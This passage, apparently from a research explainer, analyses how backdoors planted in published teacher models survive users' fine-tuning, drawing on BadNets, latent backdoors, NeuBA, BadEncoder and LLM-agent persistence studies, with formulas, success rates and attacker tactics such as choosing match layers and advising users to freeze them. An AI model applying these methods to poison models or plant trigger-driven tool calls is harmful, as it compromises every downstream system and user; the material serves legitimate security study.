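# Why an attacker loses control of a poisoned teacher model after publishing it, and whether the trigger survives

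## What does an attacker give up by publishing a poisoned model?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described this attack on deep neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). One of their classifiers read road signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

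An attacker who trains a model and delivers it ready for use controls all of its training. But most organisations can't afford to train a large network from scratch, so they download a published one, called the teacher model, and train it further on their own data. This further training is called fine-tuning, the resulting model is the student model, and the whole practice is called transfer learning. An attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher gives up control of the fine-tuning, because the user decides how to do it.

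### A published teacher and a company's student

Suppose a developer publishes a 16-layer face-recognition model that tells celebrities apart, and a company wants a model that recognises its own staff. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) studied backdoors in this arrangement in *Regula Sub-rosa*. Their teacher was VGG-Face, which can identify about 2,600 people, and 65 public figures outside that group stood in for the staff.

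A photograph enters at layer 1. Each of the first 15 layers turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its representation of the photograph. Layer 16, the head, turns the last list into one score per celebrity. The company doesn't need scores for celebrities, so it copies the first 15 layers and adds a new head with one output per employee.

| Layers | Source of the weights | Effect of the company's training |
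|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | The teacher | None: these layers stay frozen |
| 15 | The teacher | Adjusts the copied weights |
| 16 (the head) | New | Learns the staff's names from scratch |

Freezing the early layers makes sense because they already extract features that are useful for any face, and because the company has too few photographs to retrain the whole network well. The teacher's usage instructions often specify how many layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues point to tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended updating only the last layer. A picture of an employee therefore passes through fourteen layers that the company has never altered before it reaches any that the company has trained.

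### Measuring a backdoor

In the running example the trigger might be a small square patch in the corner of the picture, and the target output, the answer the attacker wants, might be the name of the finance director. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that give the target output. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts it only over inputs that do not belong to the target class, since a picture of the director should come out as the director anyway:

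$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{x\in D : f(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|D|}$$

Here *D* is the set of test pictures of other people, *T*(*x*) is picture *x* with the patch added, *f* is the student and *y*ₜ is the director's label. The flip rate adds a condition, namely that the answer was something else before the patch went on:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{|\{x\in D : f(x)\neq y_t \ \text{and}\ f(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|D|}$$

Out of 100 pictures of other employees, the student might misidentify 4 as the director without a patch and 90, including those 4, with it. The ASR would then be 90% and the flip rate 86%.

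Papers use different names for these measures. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, report a "label flip rate" that does not check the model's answer before the trigger is added, so it is an ASR as defined above. In their sentiment task, an unpoisoned model scored 4.2% on it through ordinary error. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes subtracting a clean model's rate on the same triggered inputs. This correction matters most when the trigger changes the input a lot, for example by rewriting a sentence, because the change may confuse a clean model too. For a number of inconspicuous text triggers, the same paper attributes most of the apparent successes to something other than the backdoor.

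### Where the attacker can act

The attack runs through six events, and the attacker is absent from the middle of it.

| Event | Who acts | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Attacker | Set the weights, the architecture and the instructions |
| Publish | Attacker | Choose where the model appears and what it claims to be good for |
| Download | User | Nothing |
| Fine-tune | User | Nothing |
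| Deploy | User | Nothing |
| Present the trigger | Attacker | Put the trigger into an input that reaches the student |

Before release, the attacker has considerable freedom to choose the model's architecture (the number and kind of layers) and to write the instructions for using it. By contrast, in the version of Gu and colleagues' attack where the attacker trained a model to order, the customer dictated the architecture. Yao and colleagues' attacker ties the trigger to the earliest layer where this works, then advises users to freeze the model at least through that layer, which looks like any other developer's advice. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could circulate the model by posing as a mirror site for well-known weights or by offering weights supposedly specialised for some field.

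The model also has to be accurate enough for people to keep it. In Yao and colleagues' face test, the student of the poisoned teacher classified 91.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 97.4% for the student of an unpoisoned teacher. A researcher with both students can see that gap, but a company that trains only one has nothing to compare it with.

After release, the attacker can only present the trigger. For the face recogniser, this means getting the patch into a picture the system will examine. For a software agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, it can mean leaving the trigger in something the agent will read. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can place it in, for instance, a file in a code repository. The attacker in that paper knows what kind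 of work the agent will do and what software surrounds it, but never sees the developer's training data. The attacker also cannot fix a mistake after release, because uploading a better-poisoned version does not change the copies users already have.

In Kurita and colleagues' formulation, an attacker who publishes a teacher model needs to make *L*(FT(θ)) small. Here θ stands for the weights that the attacker releases, FT for whatever fine-tuning the user chooses after the release, and *L* for a loss, a number that is small when triggered inputs give the target output. An attacker who delivers a finished model only needs to make *L*(θ) small.

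### What the user decides

Fine-tuning (FT) involves several separate decisions, made after the decision to use the teacher at all. Each of these decisions can affect whether the trigger survives.

- The labels: a trigger that makes every face resemble the finance director's cannot produce the director's name in a student that has no label for the director.
- The layers to update: training may rewrite the weights that respond to the trigger, whereas frozen layers carry them into the student unchanged.
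- The data: examples like those the attacker prepared for may leave the trigger's effect alone, while unfamiliar ones may disturb it.
- The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights: a higher rate tends to carry the student further from the weights the attacker picked.
- The number of steps, and of separate rounds of training: every additional one is another occasion on which the trigger's effect may fade.
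- The training method: imitating good examples and earning rewards for successful attempts push the weights in different directions, and a trigger may withstand one better than the other.
- Whether to use the model at all: a user who settles on a different teacher never receives the trigger.

Yao and colleagues planted their trigger at layer 14 of the face recogniser, and its success rate fell to 0% once the user's training extended to any earlier layer. Kurita and colleagues tried a simple poisoning method on a sentiment classifier. It succeeded on 100% of triggered sentences when the attacker had the user's own training set. With a different collection of film reviews, success fell to 14.5%, but with two other substitute collections it was again 100%. A mismatch in the data can therefore ruin the attack or make no difference, and an attacker who does not know the user's data cannot predict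 which. Even when the attacker used a more elaborate method and had full knowledge of the data, a higher learning rate in the user's training cut success from 100% to 65%, though it also lowered the user's accuracy on clean text by about two points.

Zhan and colleagues compared training methods. In a coding model with 7 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate examples of completed tasks, lowered the ASR from 100% to 20%. They then applied reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the outcomes of the model's own attempts, and the ASR stayed at 20%. These results come from different models and different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the choices against each other. They do show that a trigger that worked every time on the day of release can work every time, sometimes or never in the student, depending on decisions the attacker does not make.

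### Less control, more reach

Some attackers keep more control than one who only publishes a poisoned model. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an attacker who alters only the teacher from one who also has access to the student's training and weights. The paper assumes that even the first attacker knows which layers the user froze, which a publisher may not know in practice.

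An attacker with access to the finished student can change it after the last training step, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive any further training. Yao and colleagues note that this opportunity is narrow, because it exists only between the end of fine-tuning and deployment, inside the victim's own systems. An attacker can instead poison the user's training data. In *BadNets*, the attacker adds triggered pictures with false labels to the training set, and training on them builds the backdoor. Each pass over these examples strengthens the link between trigger and target. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) contrasts this with the release of poisoned weights, where the link exists before the user begins training. The user's clean data contains no trigger and no examples designed to maintain the link, and training on it may or may not erase the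 link.

In exchange, the attacker can compromise more systems. Tampering with a company's data or finished model compromises only that company, and each further victim requires another break-in. A poisoned teacher can pass its backdoor to every student derived from it. Yao and colleagues add that this can happen months or years later, even for a target that no existing model has to recognise yet. For example, if 200 companies each built a student from one poisoned teacher and the trigger worked in only 5% of them, the attacker would have compromised ten systems instead of one, but couldn't choose which ten. These figures are invented, and real outcomes would probably be more clustered. Users who follow the same instructions make the same choices, so the trigger is likely to either survive in most of their students or fail in nearly all of them.

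### Composer 2 and its teacher

Some commercial products start from other developers' weights, even at the largest scale. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with AI agents, has a coding model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, followed by a short phase of SFT on coding tasks and then large-scale RL that updated all the weights. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of the supply chain they have in mind. The case is useful because Cursor documented who decided what, and nothing in it suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

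When choosing a teacher, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with at least two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 did better on coding knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.2 did better at keeping track of edits to a file and predicting the text of Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and how efficiently it ran on the company's infrastructure. An attacker who had poisoned one of the rejected models would have gained nothing from this product, for reasons an outsider could hardly have foreseen. But a single release can also be used for more than one product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, also began from Kimi K2.5's open weights.

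Cursor's launch post of 19 March 2026 did not say that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* recounts. Outsiders noticed, and on 20 March the Kimi team confirmed it in a public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The team added that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

### Effect, aim and knowledge

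"Does the backdoor survive?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the trigger still changes the student's output, whether the new output is the one the attacker wanted, and whether the attacker can find out.

Gu and colleagues showed that a trigger can still cause errors after the user retrains the model, even though the attacker hasn't chosen which wrong output will appear. They gave a classifier of U.S. road signs a trigger meant only to cause errors, and it cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%. Then, acting as the user, they replaced the output layer and retrained the last three layers on Swedish signs. The new classifier was right about 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones, so the trigger still did damage, but far less. In the company's building, the equivalent would be a patch that makes the system mistake an intruder for an arbitrary employee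 when the attacker had planned on the finance director. ASR and flip rate both count only the target output, so either can be low even when the trigger still disrupts the student badly.

Whether the attacker can find out if the trigger survived depends on how much of the student is visible from outside. Researchers have the weights and can run hundreds of triggered inputs, but the attacker may not even know which products descend from the poisoned teacher. Sometimes this can be discovered. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, found ways to link image-recognition students to their teachers from the outside, and Composer 2's origin was public a day after the launch. The attacker still has to try the trigger on the live system, at some risk of discovery, and a failure could have several causes. The company may have left the director out of its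 labels, its training may have erased the trigger, or it may have used another teacher. The trigger may also be unreliable. At the 20% success rate that Zhan and colleagues measured, five independent attempts would all fail about one time in three, and an attacker who saw only those failures could not tell that student from a clean one.

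## Can the attacker choose the output before the user has chosen the labels?

A classifier's head maps representations to labels, and the user replaces the head. Suppose an attacker poisons the celebrity recogniser so that it labels any photograph with a patch in the corner as celebrity number 1,204. The poisoned layers 1 to 15 give every patched photograph a representation like those of that celebrity's own pictures. Even if the company's training leaves these layers unchanged, its student has no output for that celebrity.

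The new head still has to output an employee's name, using weights it learned from clean photographs of staff. None of those photographs had a representation like celebrity 1,204's, so the head will label a patched photograph as whichever employee's weights happen to give that representation the highest score. That could be the finance director, but the attacker can't control which employee it is.

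### From American signs to Swedish signs

Part of a backdoor can remain after this change. In a road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, retraining a poisoned teacher on Swedish signs weakened the trigger without removing it. The teacher had been trained to sort American signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Each triggered sign in its training data had a random wrong label. The student had to sort Swedish signs into five classes: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. Retraining left the teacher's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, unchanged. Gu and colleagues also retrained a clean teacher in the same way for comparison.

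| Teacher | Student's accuracy on clean signs | Student's accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Poisoned, trigger response multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Poisoned, trigger response multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger covers part of the sign, so it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points even for the clean teacher's student. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for the poisoned teacher's student, so the backdoor itself accounts for about 11 points. The effect varied by class. On mandatory signs, accuracy dropped 22 points for the poisoned teacher's student and only 5 for the clean teacher's student. On warning signs the drops were 23 and 17 points, so most of the damage there probably came from the patch hiding the sign. The poisoned teacher's student was more accurate than the other on clean signs, so a user who compared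 the two on those signs would have had no reason to suspect it.

The last two rows of the table come from a stronger version of the attack. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the teacher's last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. These neurons also responded to it in the Swedish student, because the user had not changed that layer. An attacker can multiply the weights leading into these neurons before releasing the teacher. With a factor of 20, the student's accuracy on triggered signs was 25 points below that of the clean teacher's student. With a factor of 100, it was even lower, but accuracy on clean signs also dropped to 59.4%, which could lead a user to reject the model.

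None of these versions lets the attacker choose a label. The transfer attack's stated aim in the paper is only to make a student label a triggered sign differently from how an honestly trained student would. An attacker who wanted a prohibitory sign read as an information sign could not ensure that result.

### A representation in place of a label

An attacker who wants the same answer every time can target the representation that the head receives, which exists before the user picks any labels. Yao and colleagues had tied their trigger to the features of a class that the attacker expects a future student to have. In 2021 two groups published attacks that tie the trigger to an arbitrary list of numbers instead, so the attacker doesn't have to predict any of the student's classes.

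Write *g* for all the layers below the head, *g*₀ for the same layers in a clean teacher, and *v* for the list of numbers the attacker has picked. The attacker trains *g* so that

$$g(x)\approx g_0(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(T(x))\approx v$$

for every input *x*, where *T*(*x*) is again the input with the trigger added. The first condition keeps the model useful. Because of the second, all triggered inputs look nearly identical to any head the user may add, so they should all get the same label. This only works if the user's training leaves *g*(*T*(*x*)) close to *v*.

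*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a version called NeuBA, for neuron-level backdoor attack. It adds the second condition to pre-training as an extra task. The attacker needs control of the pre-training and a general collection of text or pictures, but no information about the student's task.

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021), the attacker makes two copies of a finished language model, freezes one as a reference, and trains the other to match it on clean text and to produce *v* on triggered text. This attacker also knows nothing about the task, but has to guess which numbers the user's head will use. Models such as BERT, a widely used language model from Google, put a special marker at the start of each text, and classifiers usually use the representation at that position. Some average the representations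 of all the words instead. Shen and colleagues planted one trigger for each case in the same model, and both worked after fine-tuning.

### Two labels

Suppose the company wants its camera to give only two answers, staff or visitor. A head can do this with a single score, *w*·*h*, which it computes by multiplying each number in the representation *h* by its weight in *w* and adding up the results. A score above zero means staff, and a score below zero means visitor.

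Let the representation have just two numbers, and let the attacker tie one trigger to *v* = (1, 1) and another to its opposite, −*v* = (−1, −1). If the user's training ends with *w* = (2, −1), the scores are

$$w\cdot v = 2-1 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot(-v) = -2+1 = -1$$

The system labels the first trigger staff and the second visitor. Whatever the user's final weights are, the two scores have opposite signs (unless both are zero), so the attacker has one trigger for each label. But if training had ended with *w* = (−2, 1), the labels would have been swapped. These weights don't exist when the attacker publishes the teacher, and they depend on the user's data and the new head's random starting values. To find out which trigger produces which label, the attacker has to show one of them to the finished system. With this simple head, testing one trigger also reveals the other's label.

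Most heads also add a constant, called a bias, to the score. If the bias were 2, the scores would be 3 and 1, and both triggers would produce the label "staff". Shen and colleagues chose opposite representations by the reasoning above, and they acknowledge that the attacker can set *v* but not the weights or the bias.

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on six tasks with two labels each. Three used text (the sentiment of film reviews, toxic language and spam) and three used images (organic or recyclable waste, cats or dogs, and two kinds of traffic sign). They planted six triggers in each teacher and then fine-tuned the whole student on clean data. The attack's success rates ranged from 91.9% to 100% for the text models and were 100% for the image models, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to that of unpoisoned models.

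These figures describe the attacker's best trigger for each label. Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five different random starting points, and the same trigger could produce one label in one run and the other label in the next. They found a trigger's label by giving the student an input that contained only the trigger. An attacker would have to send the same query to the live system, as in the example above.

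Later in 2021, Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned BERT model that the NeuBA team had released and reported each trigger's success rate after fine-tuning. One of the six triggers reached 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%, and the average was 31.0%. With the same six triggers, Shen and colleagues' own method had success rates from 59.8% to 98.7%, with an average of 78.3%. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, and each text contained the trigger only once, at the beginning. Their results are still compatible with the NeuBA paper's, because a model can have one excellent trigger and five poor ones. An attacker who can try all six triggers only needs the best one to work, but the average is a better guide to the chances of an attacker who gets a single attempt.

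Shen and colleagues preferred to measure success by how many times the trigger has to appear in a text before the student's answer changes. Across nine two-label datasets covering sentiment, abusive language and spam, the average ranged from 1.00 for short film-review sentences to 6.17 for long e-mails. A trigger repeated six times is easier to notice, though six short words are still a small part of a long e-mail.

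They also varied the amount of clean data. Most of their students trained on 8,000 examples. The triggers generally weakened once the user had more than 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Extra passes over the same data weakened the triggers much less. They point out that most of the classification datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, have fewer than 100,000 examples. The attack is therefore plausible against a typical small project, but much less so against a company with a large archive of labelled text.

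### More labels than triggers

With ten labels, two opposite representations can reach at most two of them. The attacker can plant more triggers and hope that one falls on the wanted label. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^{6}\approx 0.47$$

The attacker would need 22 triggers to raise this chance to 90%. In a company with 200 employees, six triggers would have a 3% chance of including one for the finance director. Even when a suitable trigger exists, the attacker has to find it by trying the triggers one by one.

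Real heads do not always spread triggers evenly across labels. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they repeated their picture tests on a network with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside the network to make training more stable. In the waste and traffic-sign tasks, all six triggers fell on the same label, so the attacker could not produce the other. If all six triggers always fell on the same label in the ten-label student, the attacker's chance of hitting the wanted label would be 10% instead of 47%.

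The attacker can influence the spread by choosing the representations well. Shen and colleagues compared two arrangements of representations made of 1s and −1s. In the gradual arrangement, the first trigger's representation is all −1s, and each later one changes another block of numbers to 1s until the last is all 1s. In the symmetric arrangement, each representation has three blocks, and each block is either all 1s or all −1s. This gives eight representations, each with its exact opposite among the others. The table shows the share of labels that at least one trigger reached, averaged over ten repetitions. The "even spread" columns, calculated here for comparison, show the share expected if each trigger landed on a label independently, with every label equally likely.

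| Task | Labels | Gradual, 9 triggers | Even spread, 9 triggers | Symmetric, 8 triggers | Even spread, 8 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |

The gradual arrangement did clearly worse than an even spread. Its neighbouring triggers have similar representations, so they probably often landed on the same label. The symmetric arrangement did about as well as an even spread or slightly better. Doubling it to 16 triggers raised the share on the YouTube task to 82%. An attacker can therefore make it likely that some trigger reaches a given label, but still doesn't know which trigger will do so until the student exists.

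Different triggers can produce the same label, as Shen and colleagues' test on named-entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a text are names, shows. They planted two triggers, and either one made the student treat almost every name as an ordinary word. Its accuracy on names fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and 0.05% with the other. An attacker could use this to hide names from the system, but not to make it mistake a person for a company.

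### Choosing the class in advance

An attacker can choose the output in advance if they guess the user's task correctly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks image encoders, which turn pictures into representations and are published without a head. The attacker picks a task and a class, such as trucks in an object classifier, and finds at least one picture of that class, called the reference image. The attacker also needs a clean encoder and a set of unlabelled pictures, which can come from a different source than the encoder's original training data. The attacker doesn't need the user's data.

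The attack then trains the encoder to give every triggered picture a representation similar to the reference image's. If the student recognises the reference image as a truck, it will probably call the triggered pictures trucks too, so a second part of the training keeps the reference image's representation close to what it was in the clean encoder. A third part does the same for ordinary pictures. In one test, removing only the second part cut the success rate from 99.7% to 59.2%. Removing only the third cut it to 9.1%, because the student became so inaccurate that it misclassified the reference image.

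The student tasks were recognising traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. In each case the user froze the encoder and trained only a new classifier on top of it. The success rates were between 95.0% and 99.7%, and about 99% or higher when the attack started from an encoder published by Google or from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. The rates include triggered test pictures that already belonged to the target class, which inflates some of them. In the house-number task, where the target was the most common digit, students of clean encoders gave the target answer on 38% and 46% of triggered pictures.

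CLIP also lets a user build a classifier without any training, by writing down the names of the labels. The model picks the name whose text representation is closest to the picture's. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered pictures here too, even though the attacker had altered only the part of CLIP that processes pictures. An attacker can also target several tasks at once. When Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks through one encoder, with a separate trigger for each, the success rates were 93.4%, 100% and 100%.

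The attack can fail even when the attacker guesses the task correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks as reference images. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the first picture, but only 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third, because the student misclassified those two. Using all three raised the rate to 99.2%. An attacker can't check in advance which pictures the user's student will classify correctly, but can improve the odds by using several.

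*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) later found a more serious weakness. It repeated the attack but let the user fine-tune the whole model instead of only the new classifier. In one case, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% within a single pass over the data. Jia and colleagues had measured 10.4% with a clean encoder on the same pair of datasets, so little of the backdoor was left. On another pair, the success rate was only 0.2% even when the user trained just the classifier, although Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5%. A misclassified reference image could explain this, but the paper says only that the attack is not stable across datasets.

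### Models that write their output

Zhang and colleagues tested only classifiers and left chatbots to future work. Missing labels are a much smaller problem for language models that generate text. The last layer of such a model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes by picking one token after another. A user who fine-tunes it for customer service or programming normally keeps this layer and vocabulary. An attacker can therefore choose a sentence or a command as the target output before release, and the student will still be able to write it.

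The user can even change the task completely without removing the target. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor with film-review data. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean reviews, and later on programming and mathematics problems. An image classifier would need a new head for a change of task this large.

For an agent, the target can be an action. Zhan and colleagues used a malicious tool call, which is a request by the model to run something through the software around it. The attacker has to know which tools the finished agent will have, because a call to a missing tool would do nothing. If a user adds a classification head to a language model, as the users in Shen and colleagues' experiments did, the attacker again has the problem of not knowing the user's labels. The student may also fail to produce a target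 that it is able to write, as Zhan and colleagues' coding model usually did after SFT.

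## What happens when the user retrains layers the attacker expected to stay frozen?

Even when the student has the label the attacker wants, the trigger works only if the layers that respond to it still do so after the user's training. Yao and colleagues designed their attack, the latent backdoor, expecting the user to keep those layers frozen.

### Making a patch look like the finance director

The celebrity recogniser has no output for the finance director, so the attacker works at an inner layer, such as layer 14 of 16. Yao and colleagues call this layer's number $K_t$.

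The attacker collects photographs of the director and of other people, then retrains the teacher with a temporary head that can tell them apart. The attacker then searches for a colour pattern that makes patched photographs resemble the director's at layer 14. Random patterns work badly. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 of them on road signs, the success rates stayed below 20%.

The attacker then changes the teacher's weights to bring the patched photographs closer still to the director's, by making this loss small:

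$$J(\theta;x,y)=\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(h_\theta(T(x)),\varphi\big)$$

The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary training loss. It is large when the model *f* with weights θ gives a clean photograph *x* the wrong label, so minimizing it keeps the model accurate. In the second term, $h_\theta(T(x))$ is the representation of the patched photograph at layer $K_t$, φ is the representation that best stands for the director at the same layer, and *D* measures the distance between them. Yao and colleagues use the mean squared difference for *D*, which makes φ the average representation of the director's photographs. λ sets how much a close match counts relative to accuracy.

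The attacker then replaces the temporary head with the original celebrity head. The released teacher has no label for the director, so checking its labels for a backdoor will find nothing. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the director to its staff list. During training, the new layers learn to associate the director's name with the representation that the director's photographs produce, and patched photographs produce almost the same representation.

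### Why the match carries through

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that the latent backdoor will, with high probability, work in the student if the user freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and the target class is among the student's labels.

The reason is that a layer receives only the output of the layer below, as Wang and colleagues also point out. Suppose layer 14 produced just two numbers, (4, 1) for the director's photographs and (0, 3) for an intruder's. After the attack, the intruder's patched photograph also gives (4, 1). Layers 15 and 16 then receive the same input for both people and must give the same answer, however the company has trained them.

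A real match is only approximate, so the proof must also assume that the student is accurate. If the student recognises the director's photographs 95% of the time, it should label patched photographs as the director about as often. This step is informal, because layers above the match could in principle separate two slightly different representations, although clean training doesn't reward this. The relevant accuracy is for the director alone, which can be much lower than the average over all staff.

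The attack therefore rests on three conditions:

- **Layers:** the user leaves layers 1 to $K_t$ unchanged.
- **Target class:** the student has a label for the person or object the attacker chose.
- **Accuracy:** the student recognises clean pictures of that class.

The attacker can't control how the user retrains the model after release, but can make a good guess at the target class. For example, a company's finance director is likely to be included in a model that recognises its staff.

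### Success with the layers frozen

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In each, the user froze every layer up to the one where the attacker had made triggered pictures match the target class. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the picture. They added it to pictures from outside the student model's data, such as celebrities' faces for a model that recognises public figures, so the attack's success rates don't include pictures that already belonged to the target class.

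| Student's task | Layer of the match | ASR, several target pictures | ASR, one target picture | Clean accuracy, poisoned teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| U.S. road signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of 65 public figures | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

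"Several" means 45 or 50 pictures of the target for the first three tasks and three for the iris task. The clean accuracies are for the versions with several pictures. The poisoned teacher reduced users' accuracy only for the face recogniser.

With only one picture of the target, the attacker has a less accurate estimate of its representation at the chosen layer, and the results vary more between tasks. The attack weakened most on digits, where the network is smallest. Yao and colleagues believe that larger networks have more room to adjust their representations. Published teachers tend to be large, which would favour the attacker.

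The teacher in the iris result recognised faces, so an attacker can prepare a teacher for a quite different student task. To do this, the attacker needs pictures from that task.

In these four tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same source as the user's. A publisher would usually have to find them elsewhere, so Yao and colleagues ran three more tests with pictures from different sources. For road signs, the attacker photographed stop signs in the street with a phone, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. For irises, the student was trained on photos that eight volunteers took of their own eyes, while the attacker cropped the target's irises out of five portraits found online. That attack succeeded 90.8% of the time. For faces, the student learned to recognise members of Congress from videos, while the attacker used low-resolution portraits of a politician from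 a web search, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. When the attacker had only one picture of the target, the average success rates fell to 67.1%, 77.1% and 90.0%, respectively.

The photographs of the target were the real-world part of these tests. Yao and colleagues do not describe printing the trigger and photographing it on a sign or a face, which would have added problems with lighting, angle and distance.

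They also used the politicians to study an attacker who isn't sure which class the student will contain. This attacker wants to impersonate a future president and prepares one trigger for each likely candidate. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets in the same teacher, but fell to 60% with nine, because the training had to match more triggers to their targets at once.

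### When training reaches the matched layer

The attacker cannot similarly cover several guesses about which layers will stay frozen. In the test that brought the face recogniser's attack success rate down to 0%, Yao and colleagues varied the number of frozen layers from none to 15. With the match at layer 14, the attack worked when at least the first 14 layers were frozen and failed when fewer were.

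The two-number example suggests why. Retraining the lower layers might move the director's photographs from (4, 1) to (5, 2). Those photographs are in the company's data, so the layers above learn to associate (5, 2) with the director's name. The data includes no patched photographs, so nothing in the training moves them to (5, 2) as well. The patched photographs might end up at (1, 3), which the new head classifies as somebody else.

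The exact boundary is slightly unclear. In the paper, the defence works if the user retrains a layer earlier than $K_t$. According to Yao, Li and colleagues' conference slides, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, retraining layer $K_t$ itself is enough. The two versions differ only for a user who freezes exactly 13 layers. In that case, the lemma gives the attacker no guarantee, but the attack could still succeed some of the time.

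The lemma gives a sufficient condition for the trigger to survive, so the trigger may still survive when that condition fails. The 0% result comes from one task and one way of planting the trigger. The best of Zhang and colleagues' NeuBA triggers survived fine-tuning of the whole student. For latent backdoors, however, a later test gave a result similar to the original. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) retrained every layer of several image models and measured flip rates of about 0.1% to 2.5%.

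An attacker would therefore like to make patched and target pictures match at as early a layer as possible, because fewer users will retrain it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, layer 14 was the earliest that worked well in the face network. The early layers produce long representations, of about 25,000 numbers, and training usually failed to make the pictures match there. Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data and computing power could use an earlier layer.

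Moving the match even one layer earlier, from layer 15 to layer 14, lowered the face student's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.0% to 91.4%, with 15 layers frozen in both cases. The earlier match lets the trigger survive the retraining of one more layer, but the lower accuracy makes the teacher less attractive to users.

### Advice the user can ignore

The attacker can now influence the user only through the published advice to freeze these layers, which many users have good reason to follow. If a company with few photographs retrains the whole network, the network can overfit, meaning it memorises those photographs and does worse on new ones. Yao and colleagues saw the face student's accuracy fall as they retrained more layers on the same data. In the iris task, which had only 16 pictures per person, they retrained just the last layer.

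Users with little data are therefore the most exposed, because ignoring the attacker's advice on which layers to freeze would give them a less accurate student. A user with plenty of data can retrain the whole network with little loss of accuracy and may remove the trigger without ever suspecting it was there.

Accuracy can also give users a reason to retrain more layers. In the iris task, a student of a clean teacher was right 90.4% of the time with 15 layers frozen and 94.4% with 14 frozen, because features learned for faces do not suit irises perfectly. A user who tried both settings would have frozen 14 layers, whatever the documentation recommended. That would have retrained layer 15, where the iris attack in the table had its match. With a match at layer 14 instead, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time when 14 layers were frozen.

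The attacker may eventually learn which layers the user froze. Wang and colleagues say that a few extra queries to a finished student can reveal this. By then the attacker can no longer move the match to a different layer, but can still judge whether presenting the trigger is worth the risk.

### Does LoRA count as freezing?

Many people now fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which falls between freezing a layer and retraining it. LoRA leaves the original weights in place and learns a small addition to them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes it as the standard way to customise large language models.

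If *W* is the grid of weights in one layer, LoRA replaces it with

$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

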